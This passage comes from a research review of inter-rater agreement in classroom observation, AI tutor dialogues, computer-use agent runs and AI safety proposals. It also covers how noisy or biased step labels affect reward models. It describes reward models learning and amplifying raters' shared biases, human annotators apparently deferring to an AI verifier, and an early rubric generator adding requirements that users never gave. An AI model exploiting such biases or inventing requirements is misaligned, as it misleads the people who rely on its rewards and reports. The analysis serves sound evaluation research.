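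Lynch, in *Seeing Through the Eyes of Classroom Observers*, used American and Japanese lessons that earlier researchers had contrasted. The TIMSS 1999 Video Study, an international comparison of mathematics teaching, found that American lessons concentrated on routine procedures, and other researchers praised the Japanese lessons for their harder problems and greater emphasis on proof. Lynch had certified raters score four public lessons from each country, with two raters per lesson on CLASS and two on the MQI. The CLASS raters were within one point of each other 83% of the time, and the MQI raters gave identical scores 77% of the time.

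The expected advantage for Japan didn't appear. The American lessons averaged 4.40 for instructional support on CLASS, against 3.97 for the Japanese lessons, and 4.00 against 3.75 for overall quality on the MQI. With eight lessons, neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that raters preferred the American lessons.

Two lesson openings illustrate what the raters may have missed. An American teacher checked homework while pupils worked on unconnected basic exercises. A Japanese teacher introduced inequalities with a problem about two brothers who give coins to a temple each day. The older starts with 180 yen and gives 10 yen a day, the younger starts with 110 yen and gives 5, and pupils had to work out when the younger would have more money left. Both raters gave both openings the lowest MQI score for richness. Lynch suggests that raters gave too little credit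 for strengths they had to infer or had rarely seen in training. But the rubric may have rightly given little credit for a good problem before pupils had done anything with it.

### Observation scores and learning

In larger studies, observation scores usually correlate modestly with learning. Gargani and Strong collect the MET project's correlations between primary mathematics teachers' observation scores and the stable part of their value-added. Depending on the method, they are 0.25 or 0.28 for CLASS, 0.18 or 0.27 for the Framework for Teaching, and 0.12 or 0.19 for the MQI. UTOP had the highest correlation, at 0.34. Delgado and Sartain found a correlation of 0.22 in Chicago.

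Random error in observation scores lowers these correlations, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Correcting the CLASS figure of 0.25 for a reliability of 0.63 raises it only to about 0.32. Correcting for differences between raters may not help, since the study of rater effects on CLASS found no benefit from doing so when relating scores to children's outcomes.

The evidence is even weaker for preschools. One study that Gargani and Strong cite found correlations of −0.03 to 0.05 between CLASS scores and learning, and Lynch cites several recent large studies with mostly null results. By contrast, Education Next's *Evaluating Teacher Effectiveness* reports that scores from trained outside evaluators in Cincinnati reliably predicted pupils' gains in mathematics and reading. Gill and colleagues also found modest but significant links between teaching practices and value-added in the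 MET data.

Even when correlations with test results are low, the rest of an observation score may partly reflect good teaching, because tests miss much of what good teaching achieves. For example, an observer may correctly credit a teacher for getting shy pupils to talk even if their marks don't change. But the low correlations do show that a reliable score can be a poor guide to learning, so anyone who wants to use it as a guide needs to check it against learning.

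### Should low agreement disqualify a label?

If raters can agree and still be wrong, agreement is a poor test for accepting labels. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that researchers in educational AI rely on it too heavily, because labels can be shallow even when agreement is high, and raters may disagree because an exchange has several valid readings. Thomas and colleagues developed the argument in 2026 and called such cases "valid pedagogical ambiguity". They object to research teams that discuss disagreements until kappa reaches 0.80 without reporting how they settled them, because this can erase legitimate differences. The RATE results support that objection.

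Their proposed alternatives vary in strength. One is comparative judgment, in which raters choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. In a reading test, this raised both agreement and accuracy, and the gain in accuracy makes it persuasive. Another is to have experts reconcile their labels. In the example given, kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after two experts discussed their disagreements. Without an outside check, that rise is no better evidence of accuracy than the RATE pairs' perfect agreement.

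They also recommend checking whether labels predict something that matters. In one project, people training as tutors answered both open and multiple-choice questions about the same skill, and human marks for the open answers correlated 0.42 with the multiple-choice scores. But Thomas and colleagues note that if a rater mistakes frustration for confusion, the labels may still predict poor performance, because the two often occur together. The most demanding check is whether a system built on the labels improves learning. Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests teaching strategies to human tutors, improved pupils' mastery in a trial. However, the trial didn't connect the use of particular strategies to learning, so it provides little evidence about whether any one label was right.

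The case for requiring raters to agree is strongest when a score decides what happens to one person. In *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions*, Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether observation data are suitable for such decisions, and define suitability partly by whether the scores cause undue harm. Even if a harsh and a lenient rating are both defensible, a teacher can still lose a job because the principal was harsh.

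The formula supports this reply, because the squared correlation between ratings and real quality can't exceed the ratings' reliability, and shared bias can only lower it. If single ratings of a teacher's questioning have a reliability of 0.23, real quality can explain at most 23% of their variance, however thoughtful the raters were. Low agreement therefore rules out relying on one person's score for one case, though high agreement isn't enough to justify it. Thomas and colleagues concede much of this when they write that persistently low agreement is risky for uses that need stable estimates across raters.

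They make a stronger case for other uses. They suggest that a project with low overall agreement can still pick out the cases on which raters from different backgrounds agree, and use them as clear examples for training teachers. The backgrounds need to differ because people with the same training may agree only because they overlook the same things. Disagreement can also be worth recording. If 60 of 100 experienced teachers approve of the hint about sixths, the split gives a fairly precise measure of professional opinion, even though we could learn little about the other 99 teachers' views from any one teacher's label.

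## How reliably do people label the steps of AI dialogues and agent runs?

People agree only moderately when they judge how well an AI agent carried out a task, and apparently a little less than when they judge whether it finished the task. In the closest direct comparison, kappa was 0.36 to 0.45 for process and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. Experienced researchers who compared proposals for AI safety research at first agreed barely more often than chance. These judgments cover whole runs or proposals. In some recent projects, models label individual steps and people check only some of the labels.

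### Why mathematics was the easy case

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of a major mistake that two people can check. A step is a major mistake if it states something false, or if nobody can reach the right answer without undoing it. In the fractions exchange, 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is a major mistake, which anyone can confirm by doing the sum. Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They screened new labellers with test questions and gave some questions to every labeller as a quality check. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first mistake, so they did not have to decide how to score correct algebra that followed from a wrong number.

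An answer key helps human labellers check the steps of a maths solution. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be bad, so a labeller who finds none knows to look again. A tutoring conversation can go badly without containing a bad turn, because the pupil may simply have been tired. A poor turn also rarely makes success impossible, since a tutor who gives too much away can still ask the pupil to try a similar problem unaided. Raters then have to judge how far the turn set the pupil back, because they can't calculate it.

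### Process and outcome in the same agent runs

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments of both process and outcome for the same agent runs. They built the Universal Verifier, a system that uses language models to grade agents that browse websites and fill in forms for a user. To test it, they created CUAVerifierBench, a collection of agent runs with human labels. At least two contractors labelled each of 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The contractors first practised on ten runs that already had reference labels.

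Annotators judged outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and process by how well the agent acted, given what the website allowed. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Agents lose process marks for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a price or giving up after one attempt.

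Annotators gave each run a yes-or-no verdict on process and also a rubric score, which is the points earned divided by the points available. In one example task, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The rubric had 2 points for running the right search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and 4 for reporting the seat price, which counted only if there were flights. There were, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1 points, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. Rosset and colleagues count a run as a process success if it scores at least 0.8, so this one fails, though one more point would have raised its score to 0.85.

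The table shows how often two annotators agreed before they had seen the verifier's output, on the 103 runs with two raters.

| Judgment | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process, rubric score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

In the yes-or-no judgments, annotators disagreed about outcome on 21 runs and about process on 28. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective. But with so few runs, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.17, so this comparison alone can't establish that process is harder to judge. The result does fit the classroom evidence that agreement falls as items require more inference.

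The cut-off probably explains part of the lowest figure. Annotators' rubric scores correlated at 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8, scores of 0.77 and 0.85 count as a disagreement, while scores of 0.10 and 0.75 count as agreement. Training on the scores themselves avoids this problem.

The annotators also all scored the same criteria, which the verifier had written for each task. Raters of a conversation might not have that help. Shared criteria make agreement easier, but any mistake in them becomes a shared bias. Early versions of the rubric generator added requirements that users hadn't given. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers, and the rubric also required ticket information, an event link and Spotify links. The agent earned 5 points out of 9 under that rubric and 5 out of 6 under the improved one. Two careful annotators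 using the old rubric would probably have agreed that the run failed.

These labels cover whole runs, so they resemble lesson scores more than step labels. They also concern web tasks, where an annotator can check a screenshot to see whether the agent found the seat price. A conversation usually contains fewer facts that an annotator can check, so people may well agree less about the quality of a single turn.

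One of the verifier's scoring rules bears directly on step labels because it covers good work that follows a mistake. For example, a user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. Under the rule, the agent loses points for the choice but not for the search, which was reasonable given what it had concluded. Uesato and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, labelled every step after the first mistake incorrect. Raters following these different rules could agree about what went wrong and still give opposite labels to every later step.

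### Correction or deference?

In the second stage, annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome judgments, about one in six. Of these changes, 33 were towards the verifier's verdict, and 31 of those 33 went from success to failure. They also changed 25 process judgments, 24 of them towards the verifier's judgment.

| Kappa between | Outcome, before | Outcome, after | Process, before | Process, after |
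|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Annotators and verifier | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The annotators agreed more with the verifier but hardly more with one another. The number of runs on which they disagreed about outcome fell from 21 to 18, but kappa also fell slightly because they now called fewer runs successful, which raised chance agreement from about 53% to about 63%. They still disagreed about process on 28 runs.

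Some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one case an annotator described, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result until reading in the verifier's report that the same list included a cheaper car, which anyone can check in the screenshots. In another case, the annotator gave credit for services that a UPS location probably offered, then rechecked and found that no screenshot mentioned them.

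Still, annotators could have produced the same numbers by assuming that a detailed machine report was right, and asking people whether they agree with a verdict encourages them to say yes. Annotators did keep five-sixths of their outcome judgments, and the verifier had failed 35% of the runs they still called successful, which is some evidence that they didn't always defer to it. They probably corrected some real mistakes and deferred in other cases. A better test would include some deliberately wrong verdicts and count how often annotators accepted them.

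The difference matters because Rosset and colleagues' main claim is that their verifier agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. For outcome, they compare the verifier's kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs, with the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57, but the 0.58 uses labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's report. With the independent labels, the verifier's kappa is 0.39 and the annotators' is 0.57, so the claim fails for outcome. It holds for process, where the verifier's kappa is 0.43 and the annotators' is 0.36 to 0.45.

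### Agreement within a team and between teams

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement about outcomes. Six computer science graduate students labeled 1,128 agent runs as successes or failures, with three students independently labeling each run. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, so two of them agreed 83% of the time on average. The paper also reports a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. The ordinary alpha could be at most about 0.67, because two people choosing between two labels agree by chance at least half the time.

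Senior reviewers then resolved the runs where the students disagreed. In a further review of 373 difficult runs, they found 18 wrong labels, so some errors can remain after several rounds of checking.

Outcome labels can also depend on a judgment about process. Sun and colleagues told annotators to fail any run in which the agent gave a correct answer without finding or confirming it in the environment. A team without that rule would label some of the same runs successful.

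Such differences between teams can be large even when the members of each team agree with each other. AgentRewardBench is an earlier collection of 1,302 agent runs, and its annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 of the runs that those annotators had labelled successful, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. This evidence is limited because only one expert reviewed the 30 runs.

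### Tutors' turns

In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Jurenka and colleagues at Google had educators judge both single replies and whole conversations by LearnLM-Tutor, a version of the Gemini model adapted for teaching. Later that year, for *LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning*, the team had experts compare whole conversations with different models. Such comparisons are useful for finding out which tutor is better, but they don't show which turns made the difference.

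In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2025), Maurya and colleagues collected labels for 1,596 individual replies to pupils' mistakes or confusion in 192 mathematics conversations. Each reply has eight labels, including whether the tutor noticed the mistake, whether it gave away the answer and whether it offered useful guidance. Separate labels would help with the hint about sixths, because the two raters could record how much the hint revealed apart from how much it helped.

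Guidance seems harder to label consistently than mistake identification. In a 2025 competition to predict such labels automatically, the best systems scored about 72 out of 100 on whether the tutor had identified the mistake and about 58 on guidance. Noisier human labels for guidance could explain the gap, but so could models being worse at recognising good guidance.

### Judging proposals for AI safety research

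An AI agent that does safety research will have to choose which experiment to run, and labeling that step requires judging the idea before anyone knows the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people agree on such judgments. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

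The pairs worked separately, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not joined their discussion. This is a much better check than agreement within a pair, which discussion can inflate. The table covers proposals that answered the same question, and chance agreement is 50%.

| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
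| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The 68% is based on just 65 comparisons, and the 83% on fewer than 20.

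Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, including comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The "correct" answer for each pair is one researcher's preference after discussion. To estimate human performance, they randomly drew one score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers and checked whether those scores favored the same proposal. After they excluded ties, the scores matched the preference in 77% of 85 pairs.

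The 77% therefore measures how often experts agree with one confident colleague on pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for a clear preference. It doesn't measure how often experts pick the better proposal, because nobody has run the experiments. It may slightly understate agreement, because the two scores can come from different people who use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Since chance agreement is 50%, 77% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.54, and the 53% agreement before any discussion or selection gives about 0.06.

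The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. It matched 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the more direct one, although under the rubric raters were not supposed to focus on directness.

The recorded discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time and clearer writing could prevent many of these disagreements. But another 23% came from different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and ease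 of execution should count.

The researchers also worked quickly, spending 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, and experts with more time might do better than 77%, but people who label thousands of steps for a reward model will rarely have ten minutes for each.

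### Step labels without an answer key

Paying several experts to study every step is expensive, so some developers have models write the labels. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, built NVProcessBench, a test set for reward models that score the steps of an agent that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The final answers can be checked against a key, but there is no key for whether a particular search was a sensible next step.

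Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored each step against written principles, such as whether the agent extracted the right information and chose a suitable search query. The researchers discarded the roughly 15% of the data where the two scores differed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They reviewed smaller disagreements by hand, then labelled steps good if they scored above the average of 0.652 and bad otherwise. Experts checked the final selection of 2,000 runs and replaced poor examples.

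This is a substantial human check, but the paper doesn't report how often two human reviewers agreed. Reviewers also concentrated on cases where the models differed somewhat, so an error that both models made could pass the first review. Discarding the largest disagreements probably removed many of the hardest steps. Because the cut-off is an average, "good" means better than the average step in this dataset, which may not be good enough for a user.

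Qwen3-235B-A22B later scored only 11.6% accuracy on the test it had helped to label, often answering the question instead of grading the step. This may mainly be a failure to follow the format, but it raises doubts about how reliable the model's original scores were. The best model, which Xu, Li and colleagues had trained for the task, reached 61.3%.

One of their examples shows an error that human checkers need to catch but would miss if they looked only at the score. The question was whether King Diamond or Bob Marley came from Europe. The agent searched for the literal word "query", and the trained reward model rightly gave that step 1 point out of 6. But the model's explanation also praised the agent for correctly identifying King Diamond as German-born, when he is Danish.

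Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, adapt the Math-Shepherd method to qualities that have no answer key, such as how engaging an explanation is. A language model calibrated on a few human ratings replaces the key and judges each completed version of a partial answer. If it approves more than half of them, the last step of the partial answer counts as good.

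Part of the error in these labels is random. Suppose the judge would approve 60% of all possible completions of some step, and the step is labeled "good" if more than half of the sampled completions pass. The step would get that label only about 63% of the time with ten completions, and about 97% of the time with a hundred. More completions won't remove the judge's biases, such as liking cheerful explanations more than pupils do.

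For tutoring, this method would require a pupil, or a convincing simulation of one, to continue the conversation many times. Shen and colleagues consider that too demanding, so they have the judge score the conversation up to the current turn. They acknowledge that this makes the labels noisier, and suggest careful calibration, several judges and checks of agreement between human annotators where feasible. The shortcut also conflicts with their view that the best test of a tutor's reply is its effect on what the student does next. If the judge scores the hint about sixths before the pupil responds, it has to predict whether she will understand it or just copy down 3/6 + 2/6.

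## What do noisy or biased step labels do to a reward model?

Random errors in step labels slow a reward model's training and make the model look worse in tests than it is, but extra labels can usually make up for them. Errors that raters share are more dangerous, because a model trained on the raters' scores will increasingly do whatever they over-reward. The two kinds of error also overlap in practice, because a reward model trained on too few noisy labels turns some of the random error into consistent bias in its scores.

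### The noise ceiling

A perfect model can't get a perfect score against imperfect labels. For graded scores, suppose that each label is the real quality of a step plus an unrelated error. The correlation between quality and label is then the standard deviation of the quality divided by the standard deviation of the label. Reliability is the same ratio in variances, so

a perfect model's correlation with the labels = √reliability

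A perfect model could correlate with a single rater's scores at most 0.48 for questioning in the German mathematics lessons, where the single-rater reliability was 0.228, and at most 0.71 for the nature of discourse, where it was 0.507. Two raters correlate with each other only at the single-rater reliability, because both make errors and the perfect model makes none.

For two-way labels, such as good or bad, suppose that every rater errs independently with probability *e*, whichever label is right. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

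agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)

A perfect model agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, which happens with probability 1 − *e*. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

In TASTE, safety researchers matched a colleague's confident preference between two proposals 77% of the time. That implies an *e* of about 0.13 and a ceiling near 87%, so a model that agreed with the labels as often as the researchers did could still gain about ten percentage points.

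The 87% ceiling holds only if every pair is equally hard. If raters never erred on 54% of the pairs and guessed at random on the other 46%, they would still agree 77% of the time, and a perfect model would also score only 77%. Most real tasks probably fall between these extremes, so 87% is an upper estimate. Even if the 85 pairs behind the 77% agreement were independent, the margin of error would put the equal-difficulty ceiling between 80% and 92%.

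### Does beating human agreement mean beating humans?

Suppose a model matches 80% of those labels, three points more than the human figure. If its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, it is right about 91% of the time, compared with 87% for one rater. But a model trained on the raters' labels may repeat their mistakes. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 67%, if it matches every wrong label, to 93%, if it matches none.

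Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, make the same point with labels that are 90% accurate. A perfect classifier scores 90% against these labels, but a classifier that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%. They conclude that recovering the true accuracy requires an assumption about how the classifier's errors relate to the raters' errors.

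Graded scores have the same problem. In the invented example with 40% real quality, 10% shared bias and 50% independent error, a perfect judge of quality would correlate with one rater's labels at 0.63. A model that had also learned the raters' bias would correlate at 0.71, so it would score higher on the test than the perfect judge.

Researchers can also make a model look better than people by scoring the two against different references. If three raters each have an *e* of 0.13 and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 95% of the time, so it is easier to match than a single rater's label. Resnick and colleagues call it misleading to compare a model's agreement with the majority to one person's agreement with another.

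### How many raters is a model worth?

Their alternative is rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgment does as well as the model. The researcher sets aside one rater's label for each item, combines the labels of *k* other raters into a prediction, and scores that prediction against the label set aside. Repeating this for *k* = 1, 2 and so on produces a "power curve" of scores. The researcher then scores the model against the same labels and finds the number of raters at which the curve matches the model's score.

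For graded scores with independent errors, the Spearman-Brown formula gives such a curve directly. The table uses 0.326, the average for the German lessons.

| Predictor | Correlation with one other rater |
|---|---|
| One rater | 0.33 |
| Average of two raters | 0.40 |
| Average of five raters | 0.48 |
| Average of ten raters | 0.52 |
| Unlimited raters, or a perfect model | 0.57 |

A model with a correlation of 0.40 is equivalent to two raters. This description is more useful to a project manager than "above human agreement" because the manager can compare the model's cost with the cost of two raters.

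Resnick and colleagues calculated rater equivalence for three published systems. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was as informative as 4.24 human raters before they calibrated its probabilities and 7.63 after. A classifier that predicts whether people will find news credible was equivalent to 0.48 raters, about as informative as having one person rate every second item. Reddit's votes on pairs of images were equivalent to 2.39 raters, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. These figures depend on combining the human labels well. When the researchers used the raw share of the human panel's votes as a probability, the Reddit figure rose to 11.41 because the panel became a weaker benchmark.

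They advise scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results, at least where disagreement reflects legitimate differences of opinion. If 60 of 100 teachers approve of the hint about sixths, a model that labels it good would score 60%. The same model would score nearly 100% against the majority vote of a large panel, and that score would not reflect the 40 teachers who objected.

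*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a simpler check, which leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that person represent the remaining annotators. If the model does better in at least half of these comparisons, the test supports using it in place of a person. The test doesn't estimate how many human annotators the model is equivalent to.

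Neither method detects bias that the raters share. A model that reproduced everything the raters have in common, including their mistakes, would count as equivalent to an unlimited number of raters.

### Training on labels with random errors

Label noise does less damage in training than in testing. A reward model sees many labels on similar steps, and random errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If raters flip the right label with probability *e*, whatever the step, then

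chance of a "good" label = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × chance that the step is good

The left side is above one half exactly when the chance that the step is good is above one half. A model that learned the noisy labels perfectly would therefore make the same decisions and rank steps in the same order as one that learned the true labels.

If raters mislabel each step with probability *e*, the measured difference between two kinds of step is 1 − 2*e* times the true difference. Suppose 60% of hints that ask a question are good, compared with 50% of other hints. With an *e* of 0.13, raters will call about 57% and 50% of them good, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 7. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a small gap takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels as it would without errors. At 77% agreement, that is about 1.9 times as many.

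The multiplier also equals 1/(2 × agreement − 1), so a project can estimate it from its agreement figure alone. The table gives this estimate for the earlier results on research proposals and agent runs, assuming independent errors at an equal rate.

| Judgment | Agreement | *e* | Ceiling against one rater | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs, outcome | 79.6% | 0.12 | 88% | 1.7 |
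| Research proposals, confident preferences | 77% | 0.13 | 87% | 1.9 |
| Agent runs, process | 72.8% | 0.16 | 84% | 2.2 |
| Research proposals, before discussion | 53% | 0.38 | 62% | 17 |

The noise in the first three rows can be offset by collecting more labels. In the last row, the labels are close to useless, and since 53% is hardly distinguishable from 50%, the true multiplier could be far larger than 17.

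A developer who knows *e* can correct for the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The corrected loss subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2*e*. When *e* is 0.5, the divisor is zero and learning is impossible. The correction restores the size of the signal but not the lost information, because dividing by a small number also magnifies the remaining random variation.

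### Experiments with random errors

Experiments that add random label errors mostly support this account. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences.

| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
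| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

Replacing a label with a random one is milder than flipping it, since a random label is sometimes right. Even so, a model trained on only 25% genuine labels kept most of its advantage over chance (0.50).

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error too. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. In theory, learning slows by a factor they call *J*, which is 1 minus the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. If both rates equal *e*, *J* is the same 1 − 2*e*. Lv and colleagues trained a model with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which made *J* only 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% for clean rewards.

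*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found losses of less than one percentage point at flip rates of 5% to 20% in code training, 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. The title slightly overstates the evidence. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is still possible.

The tolerance also varies between models for reasons that *J* doesn't capture. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30% of rewards, although a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21 points. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained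 a version of the same model on worked solutions and then rewarded it by coin flip, and it didn't improve. A higher score on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the labels taught the model anything.

### When random errors aren't harmless

The calculation above assumes that raters err equally often on every step, which they rarely do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content and the two responses.

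Suppose raters err on 5% of easy steps and 46% of hard ones, and a fifth of the steps are hard. The average error is only 13%, but on the hard steps 1 − 2*e* is 0.08, so learning to judge them takes about 156 times as many labels as it would with perfect ones. If the error rate on some kind of step rises above 50%, the model learns the wrong rule for that kind of step, and more labels only reinforce the error. This could happen with hints that look unhelpful until several turns later.

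In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled. He trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after swapping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the clearest differences or on those with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal. In the smaller of his two models, it reversed 40% of preferences, compared with 23% when he swapped the clear pairs. People are also most likely to err on close pairs.

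Uneven error rates can make a reward model accept too many bad steps. If raters accept 30% of bad steps but reject only 5% of good ones, *J* is 0.65, and a step needs only a 31% chance of being good for raters to approve it more often than not. A model that calls such steps good will still rank steps in the right order, so the bias does less harm to a developer who only wants the best of several candidates than to one who wants to block every bad step.

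In reinforcement learning, false acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues held *J* at 0.3 while training models to write code. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Having only a few raters also violates the independence assumption. If two people each label half of 100,000 steps, their momentary mistakes will cancel out, but one labeller's dislike of rhetorical questions will affect half the data. The model can learn that dislike as easily as it learns real quality. With fifty labellers, most such personal tastes would average out.

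Automatic step labels also have dependent errors. Math-Shepherd scores a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that these scores depend heavily on which model completes the solution. A model that reflects on its work can correct an earlier mistake and still reach the right answer, so the bad step receives too much credit no matter how many times that model is run.

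### Combining step scores

A developer who wants one reward for a whole dialogue has to combine the step labels, and the method determines how much label errors affect the result. With ten steps, an *e* of 0.13 and independent errors, averaging works well because the error in the share of steps marked good has a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.34 for a single label.

Requiring every step to pass works badly. The chance that a rater labels all ten steps correctly is

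(1 − 0.1326)¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

A flawless dialogue would therefore pass only 24% of the time, compared with about 4% for a dialogue with one bad step. The rule is still somewhat informative, but three-quarters of flawless dialogues would receive the same reward as bad ones.

Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked every step after the first mistake as incorrect, a rule that can turn one false alarm into several wrong labels. If a rater wrongly objects to the third step of a flawless ten-step dialogue, eight labels are wrong. With a 13% chance of a false alarm at each step, the rule would mislabel about half of the steps in such dialogues on average. False alarms should be much rarer in mathematics, where a labeller can check the supposed mistake.

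Rahman and colleagues tried several ways of turning step judgments into a reward for mathematics. One was

reward = 0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × verdict on the whole solution

With ten steps, a wrong step label changes this reward by 0.04 and a wrong verdict changes it by 0.6. If both kinds of label were equally likely to be wrong, nearly all the noise would come from the verdict. A developer who uses such a formula for tutoring should therefore spend more on checking verdicts than steps.

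All of this arithmetic changes if one rater labels the whole dialogue. A rater who likes the tutor's opening may be generous for the next nine turns, which is the halo effect over time instead of over rubric items. If the errors on any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of *n* labels is

(variance of one error / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten steps and a ρ of 0.3, the ten labels reduce error only as much as 2.7 independent ones would. Adding more steps could never raise that equivalent above 3.3. Correlated errors do help when a dialogue passes only if every step passes. In the extreme case where a rater gets either every label right or every label wrong, a flawless dialogue passes 87% of the time instead of 24%, but the other 13% of the time every label is wrong.

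Rahman and colleagues describe a similar dependence in step labels from a language model that was given the correct final answer. The model tended to approve flawed steps if the solution ended correctly and to reject sound steps if it didn't. Reward models trained on its labels still scored higher on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution (66.4) than those trained on labels from a single check of each solution without the answer (63.9). Those trained on majority votes of 16 checks without the answer did slightly better, at 67.5.

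The 16 votes weren't independent either. A single check matched the researchers' own labels for 788 steps 76% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 89% of the time. If the checks had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Mistakes in the researchers' labels may explain part of the gap, but the checks probably also shared some errors.

### How a small bias grows

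Suppose raters compare pairs of hints that teach equally well, and choose the warmer one 55% of the time. Few audits would detect this preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into scores, this preference gives the warmer hint a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

A developer then trains a tutor to earn more reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. Let β be the strength of this optimisation, with higher values allowing the tutor to move further. If warmth is unrelated to the rest of the reward, the ideal result of training is

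odds of a warm hint after training = odds before × (0.55/0.45)^β

If the tutor starts with 20% warm hints, the shares are as follows.

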